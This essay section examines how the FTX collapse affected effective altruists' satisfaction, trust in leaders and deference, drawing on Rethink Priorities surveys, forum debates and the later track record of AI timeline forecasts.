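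Commenters offered other explanations. Matt Sharp pointed to high inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices. The post's author replied that Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value before FTX failed, whereas the figures began falling just as FTX failed. The author added that neither inflation nor Bitcoin's price would make people use the forum less. West noted that many EA organisations had cut back their outreach after the collapse, so fewer people were hearing about EA. Several measures at 80,000 Hours, which has a large outreach team, dipped in early 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. CEA's Angelina Li found that early-stage interest across a group of EA organisations still grew by about 30% in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

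Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, said that the board of its parent charity had told his team to pause its end-of-year campaigns, and that the post's choice of dates exaggerated the fall in pledges. But he agreed that FTX had done much more damage than EAs commonly recognised. He said that committed members, who normally did much of the work of persuading others to pledge, had become less willing to do it.

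Given Freeman's observation, these figures are poor evidence about trust in leaders. A member who stops recommending EA to colleagues may have lost trust in MacAskill, or may just want to avoid talking about Bankman-Fried.

West guessed in the comments that when Rethink Priorities surveyed members again, their opinions would have moved back towards what they were before FTX collapsed. He said CEA might change some of its priorities if they hadn't.

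### A year later

Satisfaction and trust had not recovered when Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people in a follow-up from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who had answered just after the collapse. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also fallen slightly further. Trust in 80,000 Hours may have fallen too, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Most respondents still trusted all three organizations.

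Because of FTX, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had, while 26% disagreed. Asked whether EA had "a vacuum of leadership", 41% agreed and 22% disagreed. One of the researchers put little weight on the leadership result because the wording might have prompted dissatisfied people to agree with a complaint they wouldn't have raised themselves.

The follow-up also tested people's memories. Respondents whom Rethink Priorities could match to their earlier answers had given an average satisfaction of 7.4 at the end of 2022, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more had come out about what leaders had known. Rethink Priorities thought it plausible that satisfaction reached its lowest point after December 2022 and then partly recovered. If respondents did misremember, their average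 error was half a point, about the size of the fall that people had reported from memory in the first survey.

By then, 13% of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied named FTX as a very important one, fewer than named the way EA prioritises causes (22%), leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%) or scandals (18%). Some mentioned sexual harassment or the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. One researcher thought much of the community had been "extremely deferential" to the central organisations, and suggested that the collapse may have weakened people's faith in them and made people more receptive to objections they had previously set aside. This would explain why long-standing complaints came up so often, but the survey had no question that could test it.

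Of the respondents, 31% said they still promoted EA's ideas or projects but no longer called them EA, 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had permanently stopped. Only 2.5% had stopped donating to EA projects. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged.

The survey almost certainly missed many of the people who reacted most strongly, since someone who has left the movement is unlikely to see its surveys. One commenter noticed that more people gave low scores of 3 to 5 than the year before, but almost nobody gave a 1, and suggested that the unhappiest members had already left. A researcher replied that so few people had ever chosen the lowest scores that the pattern could be chance. That is possible, but the commenter's explanation seems likelier than the alternative, that angry former members came back in large numbers to complain.

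### The latest figures

The next full EA Survey opened on 9 December 2024 (Sleegers and Moss, 2024). Average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 2022 level.

| When people answered | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| From December 2024 | 7.11 |

Sleegers and Moss are the source of the 6.95 for late 2022. The follow-up report gave 6.99 for roughly the same people.

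Some of this apparent recovery may come from changes in who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited some of the smaller survey's respondents through the forum, and they were less satisfied than those it emailed, which probably made the low point look lower than it was. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022, and some of the missing people may have been unhappy members who had left. Newcomers also tend to be more satisfied, so the average rises when they replace longtime members, even if nobody's view changes. Those who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those who joined before 2010.

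Rethink Priorities published no figures for trust in leaders with these results, and members can be content with the community while having a low opinion of its leaders. The most recent measurements of trust appear to be from the winter of 2023–24.

### What nobody asked

In 2022 and 2024, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists how far they agreed that EAs should defer to mainstream experts on most subjects rather than favour contrarian positions. In 2022, 23% agreed and 46% disagreed (Elsey and Moss, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*). In 2024, about 21% agreed and 50% disagreed, a change of about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization*). People who gave AI risk a high priority were less inclined to agree.

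The statement is about mainstream experts, most of whom are not EA leaders. Someone who rejects it may work everything out alone, or may ignore the economics profession but defer to Open Philanthropy's researchers. One forum user complained that it also makes people choose between deferring and being contrarian, which leaves out anyone who learns what the experts know and sometimes overrules them. The 2022 survey was open both before and after the collapse, so its average isn't a purely pre-collapse baseline.

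In the follow-up survey, where people could write in their reasons for dissatisfaction, some complained about deference. Rethink Priorities counted "unwarranted deference" together with groupthink and overconfidence, so there is no separate figure for it.

Some members hoped the loss of trust would make people defer less. One forum user, shocked by the 31% figure, thought it might at least encourage members to develop their own views. Another didn't want the old trust back, because it had bordered on hero worship. In the comments on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone was measuring damage to EA's brand, money, membership and activity, and asked whether people had also changed how they did things.

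None of these surveys asked members whether they had come to rely less on leaders' judgment. A member could have told Rethink Priorities that they had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders while still relying on the same person's date for transformative AI. The October 2022 survey asked people whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Repeating it could have shown a change, but no repeat seems to have appeared.

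## Whether the reassessment reached AI risk and timelines

### Cowen's argument

In November 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen argued briefly on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the collapse should lower people's trust in the movement's forecasts of existential risk. Hardly anyone connected with the FTX Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. Threats to humanity are more distant and come from far more complex systems, so he doubted that the same people could predict them. He preferred spending money on talent and good institutions to refining such predictions.

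Cowen's argument assumes, without saying so, that foreseeing the end of a fund takes much the same ability as foreseeing the end of humanity. But in another post that month, he advised readers to treat the collapse as one data point, and said that anyone whose first response was to condemn EA more strongly should worry about their own thinking.

*Doing EA Better* opened its case that EAs reason badly as a group by quoting Cowen's argument. One critic in the comments called it one of the dafter points a serious person had made about FTX. The critic said that "existential risk" meant something like human extinction in one half of the argument and the failure of an organisation in the other. EAs had spent a huge number of hours on the first and almost none on the second, so in the critic's view their neglect of FTX was little evidence of the quality of their work on AI. Another commenter quoted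 a parody by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a journalist asks why anyone should trust forecasts to the year 2200 from a climatologist who couldn't predict the mass shooting that wounded him.

Some readers thought the parody let EA off too lightly, because a climatologist claims expertise only in the climate, whereas the Future Fund claimed expertise in existential risk generally. One suggested comparing the fund to a climate organisation that builds its headquarters on a flood plain without insurance. If the building flooded, people would reasonably think less of the organisation's work on climate risk.

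*Doing EA Better* replied that the two kinds of risk are connected, because the danger to humanity presumably depends on how much research people do on it, and the collapse had cut the money for that research. It added that a simple exercise in mapping what the movement relied on would have exposed its vulnerability to FTX. Its critic answered that everyone already agreed EAs had managed that risk badly. The funding connection is real, and it gives people who care about existential risk a reason to watch their donors, but it gives them no reason to change a 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 2% or 30%.

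A different commenter said that EAs had made no forecast about FTX at all, rather than a bad one. *How could we have avoided this*, a forum post about the collapse, similarly argued that EAs had never treated serious wrongdoing at FTX as a possibility worth discussing, although even a 1% chance of such a scandal would have justified one person thinking about it full-time. This criticism applies to existential risk better than Cowen's does, since it suggests that the worst danger may be one that nobody has listed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, had already put the existential risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 1 in 30 over the next century. A reader who accepted the criticism might raise that estimate without changing the one for AI.

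### How much a missed fraud should count

Alexander thought EAs were blaming themselves too much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 250*, written that November, he pointed out that venture capitalists, rival firms, hostile reporters, Congress and the financial regulator had all missed the fraud too. He wrote that anyone who thought they could have done better should start a company, make $10 billion and give it to the victims. But he had trusted the people at FTX himself and would have recommended the exchange to anyone who asked, so he told readers to lower their opinion of him.

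How far members should lower their confidence in a leader's judgment depends on how often good judges make the same mistake. Suppose a member is 70% confident that a leader is a good judge of people. Suppose also, with invented figures, that good judges miss a well-hidden fraud 80% of the time and poor judges miss it 95% of the time. The chance that the leader is a good judge and misses the fraud is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that the leader is a poor judge and misses it is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If the leader does miss it, the member's confidence should fall only to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.285), or about 66%, because most good judges would miss the fraud too.

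Suppose instead that someone had warned the leader. Good judges should do much better after a warning, so assume they miss the fraud 30% of the time and poor judges miss it 80% of the time. The two products become 0.21 and 0.24, and confidence that the leader is a good judge falls to about 47%. If TIME's account of the 2018 warnings is right, missing the fraud should damage a leader's reputation for judgment far more than it would have without a warning.

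How much a leader's misjgudment of people should lower confidence in their AI forecasts depends on how closely the two skills go together. If 60% of good judges of people and 50% of poor judges are reliable AI forecasters, the member starts out 57% confident in the leader's AI forecasts. That falls to a little under 57% after the unwarned miss and to 55% after the warned one. If the figures are instead 80% and 30%, confidence starts at 65% and falls to 63% after the unwarned miss and 53% after the warned one. Cowen and his critics were in effect disagreeing about how closely the skills are linked, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

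One commenter thought that missing the danger at FTX was embarrassing evidence about leaders' general competence but a poor guide to their forecasts of catastrophe. The commenter gave the example of a stranger who predicts a pandemic of "pigeon flu" next month with arguments too technical to follow. Learning that the stranger had been badly wrong about Ebola, SARS and covid-19 would be damning. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would matter less, and a dismal record at video games would hardly matter. To the commenter, missing the danger at FTX was like the mistakes in the statistics paper. Another commenter would have thought much less of leaders if they had never considered that FTX's money might disappear, but only slightly less if they had considered it and got the odds wrong. Leaders stayed silent on lawyers' advice, which made it hard to tell which had happened.

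By this reasoning, most of the people whose timelines effective altruists had adopted should have lost very little credibility, because only Karnofsky, of the leading names in Clarke's survey, had reportedly been warned.

### Deference on AI after the collapse

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release gave effective altruists an obvious reason to change their minds about AI that was unrelated to Bankman-Fried, so the reasons they gave are better evidence of whether FTX influenced them than the timing is.

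The forum writer who had urged members to say "that doesn't make sense to me" also asked why EAs were "herding together and regurgitating others' claims" about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, instead of testing dozens of strange ideas of their own. The writer thought nobody understood alignment yet, so there was not much expertise to defer to. This complaint didn't depend on FTX, though. The essay had grown out of a conversation about the investor Peter Thiel, and the writer described Bankman-Fried as only an illustration.

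Before the collapse, the FTX Future Fund had launched a prize for arguments against its own views on AI. Later in November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it would hold a similar contest early in 2023, and said it expected people to be able to adapt their Future Fund entries easily. Because the contest continued something the Future Fund had begun, it is poor evidence that FTX's collapse had made funders more willing to hear dissent.

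Yudkowsky later complained that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, although its own people later moved the other way. A contest like this can reward people for working out their own views, but the funder still decides which disagreements are good.

Some members were already checking the forecasts they had taken from others. In the month of the collapse, one forum user revised the assumptions that seemed wrong in Cotra's biological anchors model. The user thought that transformative AI would need less computing power than Cotra had assumed and that algorithms were improving faster, and gave less weight to the model's comparisons with evolution and the human genome. These changes moved the median date at which enough computing power would be available to 2036. The user's reasons were all technical and did not depend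 on FTX's collapse.

A clearer link appeared in a November 2023 exchange on LessWrong about AI policy. One participant had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing enough to judge it, taking cues from a colleague who took hers from Yudkowsky. The participant described "an army of earnest young people" who believe that AI is the world's most important problem but can't tell which work on it helps. So they recruit others, raise money and run for office, and they learn whom to trust by noticing whom everyone else respects. Bankman-Fried had shown that this process could win great reverence for someone who didn't deserve it. The participant thought the process was dangerous even when the people at the top were honest and brilliant, because nobody could easily tell whether their projects did more good than harm. The participant's examples included the founding of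 OpenAI and Anthropic, for which they held the movement partly responsible.

But the same participant described a specific change of habit that had a cause other than FTX. The participant had accepted a gloomy view of how the world would react to advances in AI, but then some advances alarmed many people and changed what governments might do. After this and similar mistakes, the participant resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when he hadn't explained his reasoning.

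AI remained one of the movement's priorities. In December 2023, in a comment on Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that surveys suggested most highly engaged EAs still ranked longtermist causes or global catastrophic risks first, and that a plurality favoured AI or existential risk. This counts against the idea that members who lost faith in MacAskill gave up on the cause he had promoted. But it doesn't show how much opinion had changed over the previous year, and a person can rank AI first without relying on anyone else's estimates.

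### How the forecasts have held up

Progress in AI has tested AI forecasters much more directly than the FTX collapse did. In a 2020 report, Cotra gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, which she defined as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. MacAskill cited the report in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and wrote that human-level AI might be more than fifty years away but could also come within twenty.

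As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The world economy is still growing far more slowly than 20% a year, so Cotra's forecast of 2050 could still be right, but few forecasters now expect a date that late. According to a 2026 forum essay, "long" timelines used to mean more than thirty years and now mean ten to twenty.

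In 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of using its money and reputation to promote the view that AI was more than thirty years off and had less than a 10% chance of ruining the world. He blamed the organisation more than Cotra because it had chosen whose opinions to sponsor, and he said his own long critique of her report had made almost no difference. If he is right, deference led people to expect AI too late, and they may have put off work as a result, which is a greater harm than the double-counting Clarke had warned about.

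In 2022 someone published a post arguing for short AI timelines, met a good deal of resistance, and retracted it a month before ChatGPT came out. Three years later a commenter wrote that the post had been right and that people who had bet against it had lost. But another commenter noted that AI had met the bet's mathematical and benchmark conditions but not the two that concerned the physical world.

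People who knew Open Philanthropy from the inside disputed Yudkowsky's account. They said that many of its staff had held shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk than those in its best-known reports, and one believed that most of its AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at those more dangerous scenarios. An engineer who had worked on its report on how quickly AI might accelerate said that the basic model had existed since December 2021, although the report looked like hindsight because it came out two months after ChatGPT.

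Another participant defended Cotra's record by comparing it with that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting many kinds of events. In her 2020 report, Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on training a single AI system by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most anyone would spend on one system to be $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. A member who lost faith in EA's forecasters after FTX and turned to these outsiders would have had less accurate expectations about training spending.

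According to another recollection, two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it said at a private talk in 2018 that they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked their audience to keep this confidential. They feared that other people would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. The precaution may have been sensible, but it meant that members who relied on public statements could not have known how seriously some insiders took short timelines.

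Yudkowsky's forecasts have a mixed record too. He gave AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, someone who had trusted the two equally on such questions should now favour him by two to one. That is a bigger change than should follow from a leader's failure to foresee the FTX collapse without having been warned. In the earlier example, that failure multiplied the odds that the leader was a good judge by only 0.84.

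Yudkowsky's most dramatic forecast, a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, is still open. One participant in the 2025 argument thought Yudkowsky had attacked long timelines much harder than very short ones, which might turn out to be equally wrong. Yudkowsky replied that it was better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of false things, and that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines like astrological signs. Both sides argued from what AI had done since 2020, and the FTX collapse had no bearing on who was right.

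### Calls for a second reckoning

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (December 2025) asked members to examine their beliefs about AI as earnestly as they had examined themselves after the FTX fraud. Bouchard expected a crash in AI investment and hoped it would be "the FTX collapse 2.0" for the movement. The lesson of FTX was hard to find because more than 99% of EAs had no personal connection to the company and there was little evidence of what their leaders knew. By contrast, Bouchard argued that nearly everyone bore some responsibility for the community's opinion on AI, including people who had no view of their own and just trusted that the community was probably right.

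Bouchard's evidence was that short timelines kept slipping. Over 2025, the estimated arrival of human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033. In one survey, 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. Bouchard also mocked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for predicting in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months.

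Bouchard's claim that generative AI could do little of practical use for businesses has held up poorly. Within a year, generative AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 didn't make the systems any less capable. One commenter had anticipated this, pointing out that the internet kept growing after many overpromising companies failed. Bouchard's point about trust still holds despite these errors, because someone who adopts the community's view of AI without checking it hasn't reasoned well, even if the view turns out to be right.

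Several commenters denied that the movement's work on AI depended on short timelines. One argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the work. Another, who had been in Oxford when EA began, recalled that by 2014 people there considered AI a contender for the most important cause, probably under Bostrom's influence, although hardly anyone thought powerful AI was close. A third said that most EAs expected powerful AI because the evidence supported it, so it didn't matter who had persuaded whom. Jason, a frequent commenter, separated two questions that Bouchard had treated as one. EAs might be spending too much on AI, or they might be spending about the right amount but reasoning about it less carefully than they did before ChatGPT, and each problem would need a different remedy.

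Even a careful forecaster's view can lose its uncertainty as other people repeat it. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when they began writing, but by publication it was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained that they kept the 2027 date because it still seemed plausible and rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The 2026 essay on timelines reported that Kokotajlo's 80% range for one version of the question ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Someone who deferred to the title alone would have believed in an earlier date than either man's median at publication, without knowing how unsure they were.

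In the discussion of that essay, one commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said these figures were close to an independent impression, and that considering other experts' views would widen the range and push the median somewhat later. The commenter reported them this way to avoid starting a deference cascade. Clarke had asked for the same clarity about independent impressions before FTX collapsed.
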